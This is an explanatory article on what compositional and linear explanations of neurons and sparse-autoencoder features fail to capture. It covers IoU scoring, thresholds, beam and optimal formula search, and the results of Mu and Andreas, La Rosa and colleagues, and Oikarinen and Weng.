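# What Compositional Explanations of Neurons and Features Leave Unexplained, and Whether It Signals a New Concept

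## What is a compositional explanation, and what does it leave unexplained?

A compositional explanation describes one part of a neural network as a combination of concepts that people already have names for. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the method. In one of its examples, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" approximates the behavior of a unit in an image-recognition network. The unit responds roughly to water that does not look blue, but it also responds to some image regions that do not fit the formula and does not respond to some that do.

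Misfits of this kind are typical. One possible reason is that the network has learned a concept that people lack. Other reasons are more mundane, and telling them apart requires being clear about what the misfit is and how researchers measure it.

### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units, often called neurons. For a given input, every unit produces a number, its activation. In a convolutional network, the kind of image network most of this work has focused on, a unit produces a grid of these numbers, one for each region of the picture. The grid shows where in the picture the unit responds and how strongly. What each unit responds to is determined by training and not chosen in advance.

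Human concepts line up with individual units far more often than with arbitrary directions, at least in one layer that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested in *Network Dissection*. This gives a reason to describe single units, since a layer's information is held jointly by all its units and random mixtures of them might have matched concepts just as well. The layer had 256 units and came from a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that had learned to recognise places. When the researchers rotated the layer's axes at random, which preserves everything the layer encodes, the new axes matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts.

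But the alignment is patchy, and many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a unit can be polysemantic even without superposition, because the network's feature directions do not line up with the unit axes.

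Either way, one remedy is to look for better directions than the units supply. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active ingredients out of a large set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs that take the vector x of activations at one point in a language model and compute

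c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the SAE learns M and b, and the vectors fᵢ are the rows of M. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the coefficients times a chosen weight α, pushes most coefficients to zero. The trained SAE has a set of directions fᵢ, called features, and for each input it computes a number cᵢ that measures how active each feature is. Researchers can compare that number with labels as they would a unit's activation.

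One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined fires almost only on apostrophes, whereas the model dimension most closely tied to apostrophes also carries other information at other activation strengths. The feature does not fire on every apostrophe, and separate features respond to those in "we'll" and in "don't".

An SAE returns features whether or not the network itself uses them, so Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latents". An SAE also doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly, and researchers call the part that all its features together miss "dark matter". This differs from the misfit of an explanation, which is what the labels fail to capture about a single unit or feature. An SAE with no dark matter could still produce features that no label fits.

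### Labels, probing datasets and masks

To describe a unit in human terms, researchers need a fixed list of named concepts, called a label vocabulary, and a set of inputs annotated to show where each concept occurs, called a probing dataset. Bau and colleagues assembled a probing dataset called Broden from several image collections. Its vocabulary has 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most of the others apply to individual pixels. Labels can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

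The same scheme works for text. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their probing dataset contained 10,000 sentence pairs, and their labels recorded, for example, whether a given common word appears in one of the two sentences.

Because labels are yes-or-no and activations are continuous, the next step is to turn the activations into a binary mask, with a 1 wherever the unit fires and a 0 everywhere else. Bau and colleagues enlarge the unit's coarse activation grid to the size of the image annotations, then set a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed. For the sentence network, Mu and Andreas count any activation above zero as firing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do the same with SAE features from image models.

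The threshold affects how well a label appears to fit a unit. Suppose a unit detects sky perfectly, and sky fills 5 percent of the pixels in the dataset. If the threshold leaves only 0.5 percent of the pixels in the unit's mask, the mask can cover at most a tenth of the sky, so the label "sky" will look like a poor fit. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that changing the threshold changes the explanations. They divide a unit's activations into several ranges, from weakest to strongest, and look for a separate formula for each.

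### Scoring a formula

The standard score for a logical explanation is intersection over union (IoU). If N is the set of pixels where the unit fires and L the set of pixels where the formula is true, then

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

The score is 1 when the two sets coincide and 0 when they share nothing.

For example, suppose a unit fires on 10 pixels. Label A covers 4 of them and 2 pixels where the unit is silent. The union is 10 + 2 = 12 pixels, so A has an IoU of 4/12, or 0.33. Label B covers 3 more of the firing pixels and 1 more silent one. A OR B applies wherever either label does, so it covers 7 firing pixels and 3 silent ones, for an IoU of 7/13, or 0.54. Real scores tend to be much lower. Bau and colleagues, who matched each unit with one label at a time, counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04.

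The missing 6/13 combines two kinds of error. The unit fires at three pixels outside both labels (uncovered firing), and it doesn't fire at three labelled pixels (false coverage). Together, these errors are the remainder of a logical explanation. A linear explanation, as in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), predicts how strongly a unit fires from a weighted sum of labels. Its remainder is the share of the activation's variance that the sum fails to predict.

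IoU combines the two errors into one score, so it can't show which one a label makes. A label that covers half of a unit's firing pixels and nothing else scores 1/2, and so does a label that covers all of the firing pixels and an equal number of silent ones. Yet only the first label leaves some of the unit's firing undescribed.

Two companion measures separate the kinds of error. Activation coverage, which La Rosa and colleagues proposed, is the share of the unit's firing that the formula covers. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) introduces detection accuracy, the share of the formula's area on which the unit fires. For A alone, coverage is 4/10 and accuracy is 4/6. For A OR B, both are 7/10, so adding B raised coverage a lot but accuracy very little.

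La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, apply the same division to IoU. They call the falsely covered locations "extras" and rewrite the score as the covered firing divided by the sum of the total firing and the extras. The total firing is fixed once the threshold is set, so a formula can score higher only by covering more of the firing or by having fewer extras.

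Either error could point to an unfamiliar concept. Uncovered firing may mean that the unit responds to something outside the vocabulary. False coverage may mean that the unit picks out a narrower class than the label does, just as "water that is not blue" is narrower than "water".

### Where a remainder may come from

Mu and Andreas reported that considerable behaviour in their image network remained unexplained. They suggested that the activations may be noisy, that the unit may make mistakes (such as firing for a wolf when it otherwise detects dogs), or that it may detect concepts absent from the Broden dataset.

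A concept absent from Broden may be either a missing label or a new concept. A missing label is a concept that people have but the vocabulary lacks. For example, one unit in their study received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which seems like nonsense until you see the images. The unit detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A new concept is one that a stated group of people does not yet have, even if they could define it using concepts they do have once someone pointed it out. The group has to be stated because a pattern that most people have never noticed may be routine to a radiologist. IoU cannot distinguish a missing label from a new concept, because in both cases the unit fires where the formula is false or doesn't fire where it is true.

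Bau and colleagues warned of this limit from the start. They wrote in 2017 that a unit matching an understandable concept would score badly if Broden lacked that concept. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) write that the approach strongly assumes a comprehensive set of labelled concepts is available, which is generally hard to achieve.

Polysemantic units leave remainders for a different reason, the limit on formula length. If a unit responds to five unrelated things and the search allows only three labels per formula, two of the five may stay uncovered even though the vocabulary has a label for each.

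Some of the remainder can also come from the method itself. Enlarging a coarse grid blurs its edges, so the mask may spill over the outline of an object that the unit detects correctly. Annotators make errors, and a search through a huge number of formulas may miss the best one. With SAE features, the extraction can also cause a mismatch. Klotz and colleagues describe how an SAE might split "striped belly" into one feature for the stripe pattern and another for the belly region. Neither feature would match the label well, even though people have the concept, the vocabulary includes the label, and the two features together capture it.

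So a remainder may come from a new concept, a missing label, a polysemantic unit, noise or the method. It is hard to tell when a remainder is evidence for a new concept, partly because the remainder depends on the vocabulary, the probing dataset and the language for combining labels, as well as on the unit. The ten-pixel unit shows how much the score can change when labels are added. Suppose label C covers exactly the three silent pixels that A OR B wrongly includes, and label D covers exactly the three firing pixels that A OR B misses.

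| Formula | Firing pixels covered (of 10) | Silent pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4/12 |
| A OR B | 7 | 3 | 7/13 |
| (A OR B) AND NOT C | 7 | 0 | 7/10 |
| A OR B OR D | 10 | 3 | 10/13 |
| (A OR B OR D) AND NOT C | 10 | 0 | 10/10 |

The unit is the same in every row. Two extra labels remove the remainder completely, and C helps only because the language includes NOT.

The dataset affects the score as much as the labels do. If the three silent pixels are all in one picture where the unit never fires, removing that picture raises the IoU of A OR B from 7/13 to 7/10. An unsuitable dataset can also produce a good fit that means very little. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, to probe a network trained to classify bird species. For the strongest activations, one of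 the best-aligned labels was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That score is high for the field, but the bird photographs contain no pool tables, so the match reveals little about what the unit does with birds.

For images, Mu and Andreas combined concepts using only AND, OR and NOT, and left spatial relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to later work. Their rules could not fully explain a unit that responded to boats only when they appeared below a bridge, even if the vocabulary included both "boat" and "bridge".

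## How are logical explanations found, and how closely do they fit?

The simplest logical explanation is a single label, and a computer can find the best one by trying them all. Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method, does this for each unit. It enlarges the unit's activation grid, builds the mask with the 0.5 percent threshold, computes the IoU between the mask and every label in the vocabulary, and keeps the label with the highest score. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as interpretable.

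The threshold applies to the whole dataset, not to each picture. A unit may fire over half of one picture and nowhere in the next hundred, but every unit's mask has the same total area across the dataset.

To see how demanding the cut-off is, it helps to rewrite IoU in terms of activation coverage (the share of the firing that the label covers) and detection accuracy (the share of the label's area on which the unit fires):

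IoU = 1 / (1/coverage + 1/accuracy − 1)

If both are 8 percent, the IoU is 1/(12.5 + 12.5 − 1), or 0.042, and the unit passes. A unit can therefore count as a detector for a label that leaves 92 percent of its firing undescribed. A unit that barely passes is still probably related to its label. This unit fires on only 0.5 percent of pixels, so an unrelated label would have an accuracy of about 0.5 percent, and 8 percent is sixteen times that.

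### Searching for longer formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the masks and the score but expanded the set of possible explanations to include logical formulas. A formula is either a single label or a combination of other formulas using AND, OR or NOT. A unit's explanation is the formula with the highest IoU among those that contain no more than a chosen number of labels.

There are too many possible formulas to try them all. If each new label is joined to the formula so far by OR, AND or AND NOT, a vocabulary of n labels gives 3^(k−1) × n(n−1)…(n−k+1) formulas with k different labels. The 1,105 labels in Mu and Andreas's image study give about 12 billion formulas of three labels and about 5 × 10³⁴ of ten, though some of these are equivalent, like "A OR B" and "B OR A".

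Mu and Andreas used beam search instead, a method that extends only the most promising candidates. It first scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of those ten with every other label in each of the three ways, which gives about 33,000 new formulas. It scores these, keeps the ten best, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Adding labels improves the fit for Unit 106 in the image network. With one label, its explanation is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three labels and 0.17 with ten. The ten-label formula lists eight places, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, and excludes football fields and railings. So the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields, and "bullring" was just the sports field whose outline fit best. The mismatch is still large. A formula would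 get an IoU of 0.17 if, for example, it covered 29 percent of the area where the unit fires, and the unit fired on 29 percent of the area the formula covers.

Beam search is fast because it discards most candidates, but it can therefore miss good explanations. Two labels that fit a unit well together may each fit it poorly alone, and if neither is among the ten best single labels, the search never combines them. It also can't later remove a label that looked good early on.

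### The fit in an image network

The image network was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained to recognise kinds of place. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units of its final convolutional layer. They probed these units with the ADE20K scene dataset, which has labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours.

The mean IoU was 0.059 with one label per unit, which is the same as Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten labels, an increase of 68 percent. Some increase was expected, since shorter formulas are still available when longer ones are allowed, but one this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). The gains beyond ten labels were small. Mu and Andreas note that this agrees with earlier work in which few units detected more than ten concepts.

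The curve flattened at a mean of about 0.1 as labels were added, so the limit on formula length probably isn't the main reason for the misfit in this layer. If most of the undescribed firing came from things the vocabulary could already name, adding labels should have kept capturing more of it. A better search might still have found more use for the extra labels.

A low IoU doesn't tell you whether the unit responds to one kind of thing or to several, so Mu and Andreas also inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand, comparing each ten-label formula with the pictures. They judged that 88 units (69 percent) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31 percent) were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 meaningful units broke down as follows:

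- For 50 units, the labels in the formula were related in meaning, such as several kinds of tower or several things found in bathrooms.
- For 28 units, the labels looked unrelated but the pictures had something visible in common. The vertical-rails unit is one of these.
- For 10 units, the formula had the form "A AND NOT B", so the unit detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue.

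The group of 28 shows the risk of interpreting formulas without looking at the pictures, since someone who saw only the words would probably have called those units polysemantic. However, the sorting depends on human judgement, and people who look for a common theme in a set of pictures can often find one.

Longer formulas also made the units look more different. With one label each, "pool table" was the best explanation for 15 units and "house" for 12, and only 42 percent of the explanations were unique to one unit. With three labels, 97 percent were unique, and with ten, all were. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that units are more specialised than Network Dissection suggested. It may be evidence of that, but with billions of formulas available, two units that behave almost identically could easily get different ones.

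A formula could also fit a unit's firing but have little to do with what the network does. To test this, Mu and Andreas used the formulas to design pictures that the network would misclassify. The layer they studied feeds directly into the final classification, so the connection weights show which units contribute most to each answer. One unit that contributes to "swimming hole" fires for water that is not blue. When they turned the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same pictures made the same mistake, which suggests that the bias comes from those pictures. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also fires for ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Not all of the other networks made this mistake.

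These cases show that a formula can miss most of a unit's firing and still pick out something that affects the network's answers. Likewise, a large remainder doesn't make a formula wrong about the part of the unit's behaviour it describes. Mu and Andreas picked the cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how often the trick works.

### When a better fit goes with worse answers

The second study by Mu and Andreas used a network for natural language inference. The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. They trained it on 570,000 sentence pairs and examined the 1,024 units in its last hidden layer.

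The study deliberately used a shallow vocabulary. Its labels recorded whether each of the 2,000 most common words appeared in the premise or the hypothesis, which parts of speech appeared, and whether the two sentences shared more than 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of their words. Mu and Andreas also added an operator, NEIGHBORS, that replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning, as measured by GloVe, a standard set of numerical word representations. They kept only units that fired on at least 500 of the 10,000 sentence pairs in the probing dataset.

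Many units follow simple word rules. One fires when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" and pushes the network towards "contradiction". Another is sensitive to gender and fires, for instance, when "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A third fires when the sentences share most of their words and pushes the network towards "implies". These rules are shortcuts, since words like "nobody" and "sleeping" are strongly associated with contradiction in the training data but don't make a hypothesis false. When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction".

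They then compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs where that unit fires. In the image network, the better a unit's explanation fitted, the more accurate the network was when the unit fired (r = 0.31). In the language network, the correlation was negative and stronger (r = −0.60).

The reversal makes sense given the labels. Recognising a place depends on the objects in it, so a unit that matches an object label is probably useful. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting words, so if a formula about single words describes a unit well, the unit is probably relying on a shortcut.

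So a poor fit doesn't by itself mean that a unit is bad. In the language network, the units that the vocabulary described worst tended to be active when the network was right. Some of them may respond to relations between the sentences that no combination of these labels can express. These relations needn't be new concepts, because people already have many concepts for how sentences relate that Mu and Andreas hadn't included. The image network tended to be less accurate when poorly described units were active, which is more consistent with noise or confusion. But a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, so it is little help in judging any single unit.

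Fits in the language network also kept improving past 30 labels, unlike those in the image network. But a high IoU can be misleading too. The formula for one unit in the language network requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis to lack "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Its IoU is 0.586, far above typical values in the image network, yet Mu and Andreas list this unit as one that their labels do not explain well.

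The reason is that the formula is true of almost any pair of sentences. If a unit fires on a share p of the inputs and a formula is true of a share q, and the two are unrelated, the expected overlap gives

IoU ≈ pq / (p + q − pq)

For p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the IoU expected by chance is 0.56. For p = q = 0.005, it is about 0.0025. So an IoU that is no better than chance for a unit that fires often can be far better than chance for one that fires rarely.

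### Weaker activations and default formulas

This problem becomes serious once researchers look beyond the strongest activations. A formula for the top 0.5 percent doesn't describe the rest of a unit's activity, which also affects the network's answers. La Rosa and colleagues blanked out different ranges of activation in a ResNet-18 and counted how often the network's answer changed. Blanking out the top 0.5 percent changed 12.9 percent of the answers. Blanking out the weakest of five ranges changed 9.7 percent, and blanking out any one of the other four changed between 11.6 and 13.8 percent.

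The Clustered Compositional Explanations method gives each range of a unit's activations its own formula. It sorts all of the unit's non-zero activations into five groups with k-means, which puts each number in the group whose average is closest. The lowest and highest activations in a group set the limits of a range. For each range, a new mask marks the pixels where the activation falls within those limits, and a beam search looks for the best formula of up to three labels.

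Five searches per unit would have been slow with the original procedure, which took over an hour for a single mask. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by first estimating the highest IoU each formula could reach. The estimate uses the size of each label's area, rough rectangles around it, and its known overlap with the unit's firing. If the estimate is too low for the formula to rank among the best, the program skips it without computing its exact score. This cut the number of formulas that needed exact scores from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time to under two minutes. Because the estimate is never below the true score, skipping these formulas doesn't worsen the beam search's result.

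The table gives the average fits for the ResNet-18, from the weakest range (Cluster 1) to the strongest (Cluster 5). The last column shows the share of units whose formula in that range was uninformative, in a sense explained below.

| Range of activation | IoU | Coverage | Accuracy | Uninformative formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5 percent, one label | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | – |
| Top 0.5 percent, three labels | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | – |
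| Cluster 5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Cluster 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Cluster 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Cluster 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Cluster 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |

Both parts of the remainder are large in the rows for the top 0.5 percent. On average, a three-label formula covers only 15 percent of the firing, and the unit fires on only 18 percent of the area the formula picks out. Using three labels instead of one hardly changed the coverage.

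The explanations for the weakest activations have by far the highest IoU, but their formulas are mostly lists of colours and other very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas appear for many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, where it produced formulas of this kind for every activation range. They call these formulas default labels because the search falls back on them when activations are random. Default labels score well because both the formulas and the weak activations they are matched with cover a large part of every picture.

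The layer examined in DenseNet-161, another image classifier, has no ReLU, so activations can be negative, and values near zero fall in the middle range instead of the lowest. The default formulas moved to the middle range too, making up 95 percent of the formulas in Cluster 3 but only 5 percent in Clusters 1 and 5. They seem to depend on how close an activation is to zero, not on whether it is the lowest that the unit produces.

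La Rosa and colleagues suggest that in these ranges the units either recognise nothing in particular or ignore what is there. If so, a mismatch between a default formula and the weak firing it is meant to describe is very poor evidence of an unfamiliar concept, since an untrained network yields the same sort of formula.

The ranges above these are more informative. One unit responds to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another unit's formulas involve windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, with no obvious connection between them. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged about 85 percent to be polysemantic, whereas Mu and Andreas found 31 percent from the strongest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues stress that such judgements are subjective, but the gap is wide enough to suggest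 that many units with a single clear theme at their strongest activations have others at weaker ones.

### How much does the search miss?

All these results rely on beam search, which may miss the best formula, so some of the remainder could come from the search rather than from the unit or the labels. La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search (first published in November 2025 and revised in 2026) can settle this because it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula the rules allow.

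The guarantee comes from calculating upper and lower limits on a formula's IoU without computing the IoU itself. In the ten-pixel unit from the previous section, label A covers 4 firing pixels and 2 silent ones, and label B covers 3 firing pixels and 1 silent one. The program can calculate limits for A OR B from these totals, without measuring how much the labels overlap. At best, the labels share no firing pixels and B's silent pixel is one of A's two, so the formula covers 7 firing pixels and 2 silent ones, for an IoU of 7/12, or 0.58. At worst, all of B's firing pixels are among A's and the labels share no silent pixels, which gives 4/13, or 0.31. The true value, 7/13 or 0.54, lies between these limits. If the program has already found a formula with an IoU of at least 0.6, it can drop A OR B without scoring it.

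The program can't drop formulas that start with A OR B as easily, because another label might improve them. So it also calculates the most that another label could add. If a third label can cover at most 3 more firing pixels, adding it with OR gives at most 10/12, or 0.83. This is above 0.6, so the program keeps A OR B as a starting point.

La Rosa and Gilpin tighten the limits by separating pixels that carry one label from those that carry several. Labels don't overlap on single-label pixels, so the program can compute the effect of each operator there exactly. OR combines the pixels of both labels, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps those of the first label. The program needs a best and a worst case only for pixels with several labels.

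The program keeps a list of partial and complete formulas and always takes the one with the highest upper limit. If the formula is partial, the program extends it with every label and operator and computes limits for the results. If it is complete, the program computes its exact IoU. Whenever the program finds a higher guaranteed score, it deletes every entry whose upper limit is below that score. When the list is empty, no better formula can exist, because the program deletes only formulas that could not have scored highest.

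For the Broden labels, which overlap a lot, the program computed limits on the scores of about 128 million formulas per ResNet unit but had to score only 47 exactly, on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the two methods on three networks trained to recognise places. They used the top 0.5 percent of activations, formulas of up to three labels, and a beam width of five. The IoU columns cover only the units for which the two methods gave different formulas.

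| Network | Beam search not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

At this formula length, beam search misses the best formula fairly often, but these misses account for very little of the gap between the explanations' IoU and a perfect score. Averaged over the whole ResNet layer, including the 91 percent of units where beam search had already found the best formula, using the best formula raised IoU by less than 0.0004. Even for the units where the methods disagreed, the better formula closed only about 0.4 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

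The choice of formula can still greatly change what a person would conclude. For one ResNet unit, beam search returned a list of three scenes: balcony interiors, indoor control towers and home dinettes. The best formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", raised the IoU from 0.088 to 0.100. This is the weakness described earlier, that a search adding one label at a time can easily miss a formula that needs two together. For another unit, beam search found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", which sounds like a unit for bedrooms and scored 0.044. The best formula, "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", scored 0.047 but has no obvious theme.

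When such different formulas score almost the same, neither deserves much trust as a statement of what the unit detects. The unexplained firing also becomes harder to interpret, because it depends on which formula is used. Firing on pixels that show a swimming pool is unexplained under the bedroom formula but explained under the other, so someone searching the unexplained pixels for a new concept would look at different images in each case.

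Some errors do not affect the score. In 17 percent of the ResNet cases where beam search and the optimal search returned different formulas, the two formulas used the same labels and had the same IoU but combined the labels differently. In one case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't be used to test that exception. The optimal search applied the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

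The guarantee covers only the formulas the search can build. The search adds labels one at a time and uses each only once, so it can't produce "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", however well that fits. The comparison also covers only formulas with up to three labels. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, and a beam search has more chances to go wrong with each label it adds, so it may miss more in the ten-label formulas of Mu and Andreas.

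## How are linear explanations found, and what do they leave over?

A binary mask records where a unit fires but not how strongly. Suppose a unit has activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on pictures of a pet dog, a stray dog, a pet cat and a chair. If everything above zero counts as firing, the formula "dog OR pet" fits perfectly. But the formula doesn't show that the unit responds three times as strongly to the pet dog as to the cat.

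A weighted sum of labels keeps that information. If each label is a vector with a 1 for every picture it applies to and a 0 for the others, then dog = (1, 1, 0, 0), pet = (1, 0, 1, 0), and the unit's activations are exactly 2 × dog + 1 × pet.

Without "pet" in the vocabulary, the best prediction from "dog" and a constant is 0.5 + 2 × dog, which gives 2.5 for both dogs and 0.5 for the cat and the chair. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared distances of the activations from their mean, 1.5, add up to 5, so the unexplained variance is 1/5, or 20 percent.

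These pictures contain nothing new. The 20 percent comes entirely from a missing label. The errors follow that label, since the prediction is too low for both pets and too high for the other two pictures.

### Fitting a weighted sum to a real unit

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng fit sums of this kind to units in image classifiers. They first average a convolutional unit's activation grid to get a single number per picture. Their explanations therefore describe how strongly a unit responds to a picture as a whole, but not where in it the unit responds.

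They then need to know how far each concept is present in each picture. They put these values in a matrix P, where the entry Pᵢⱼ approximates the probability that concept i is present in picture j, as a person would judge it. If annotations exist, the entries are simply ones and zeros. If not, they estimate the entries with SigLIP, a model that turns both text and pictures into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones:

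Pᵢⱼ = σ(a tᵢ·vⱼ + ab)

Here tᵢ is the vector for the concept's name, vⱼ is the vector for the picture, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose a and b to match the estimates as closely as possible to known labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Using a model makes a large vocabulary practical. For ImageNet networks, they used 8,438 concepts from the ImageNet class names, the Broden labels and a list of English nouns.

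The next step is to find the weights. If q is the list of the unit's activations on the pictures, they choose the weights w that minimise

‖wᵀP − q‖² + λ(0.99‖w‖₁ + 0.005‖w‖₂²)

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. This still leaves too many concepts to read, so a greedy search shortens the list. It tries the ten concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that most improves the prediction on a separate set of pictures. It repeats this until it has ten concepts or no candidate raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by at least 0.02. Finally, it refits the weights of the chosen concepts without the penalty.

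For a ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18, the linear explanations had 4.7 concepts on average. One unit's explanation is 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. A weighted sum can evidently describe a polysemantic unit as easily as a formula with OR can.

The stopping rule adds to what the explanation leaves out, because it excludes a concept that would raise the correlation by only 0.01, even though the concept is in the vocabulary and the unit responds to it. When Oikarinen and Weng skipped the greedy search and took the five concepts with the highest weights, the average score of their annotation-based explanations rose from 0.29 to 0.31, so the rule lowers accuracy slightly.

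### Why fit the weaker activations at all?

Most earlier methods explain only a unit's strongest activations. To measure how much this leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of the ResNet-50 to zero in turn and ran the network on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture they measured the change in accuracy and in loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. They expressed each change as a fraction of the network's total, averaged the two, and called the result the unit's impact on that picture. Then they calculated how much of the unit's total impact, ignoring signs, came from the pictures that activated it most strongly.

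| Pictures with the strongest activations | Share of all pictures | Share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

A picture among the top 100 has nearly eight times the impact of an average one, but 100 pictures are too few to account for much of the total. Impact is more concentrated in later layers. The top tenth of pictures accounts for 39 percent of the impact in the last block of layers, compared with 12 percent in the first layer.

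These figures are consistent with the blanking experiment of La Rosa and colleagues. But an activation can affect the output without having a describable meaning. Since default labels dominate the weakest ranges, much of this effect may come from activity that no explanation, logical or linear, would capture.

Some of it can be described, though. One ResNet-50 unit fires most strongly for snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly for dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the strongest activations miss the weaker response.

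### Predicting activations on unseen pictures

Oikarinen and Weng test an explanation by simulation, a method that OpenAI researchers introduced for language models. A good explanation should make it possible to predict the unit's activation on a new input. The simulator is a second, more powerful SigLIP model. It estimates how far each concept in the explanation is present in a picture, multiplies the estimates by the weights and adds up the results. They use a different model from the one that helped write the explanation because a misunderstanding shared by both steps would inflate the score.

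The correlation score compares the predictions with the real activations on pictures not used in the fitting (10,000 for ImageNet). The table gives averages for the second-to-last layer of five networks. The first column of scores is for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that gives each unit a single concept. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the prediction explains after the best rescaling, so the last column shows the share that an average score for the SigLIP-based explanations leaves unexplained.

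| Network | One concept (CLIP-Dissect) | Linear, from annotations | Linear, from SigLIP | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, objects | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 86% |
| ResNet-18, places | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 81% |
| VGG-16, small photographs | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 75% |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 88% |
| ViT-L/32, objects | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 95% |

The linear explanations are clearly better than the single concepts, yet they leave most of the variance unexplained. (The true averages are somewhat lower than the last column, because units with high scores count for more once the correlations are squared.)

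A second test, ablation scoring, asks whether the predictions could stand in for the unit inside the network. If L is the network's loss on a picture, the score is

α = 1 − Σ|L(prediction) − L| / Σ|L(mean) − L|

The numerator is measured with the unit's real activation replaced by the predicted one, and the denominator with it replaced on every picture by the unit's mean activation. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the mean scores 0. For the ResNet-50, the SigLIP-based explanations averaged 0.073, while no earlier method got above 0.022. So replacing a unit with its SigLIP-based explanation caused only about 7 percent less disturbance than replacing it with its mean.

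Oikarinen and Weng offer three possible reasons for the low scores. The units may have no simple explanation, the explanations may be poor, or the simulator may be poor. They believe the first reason accounts for a large part of the problem.

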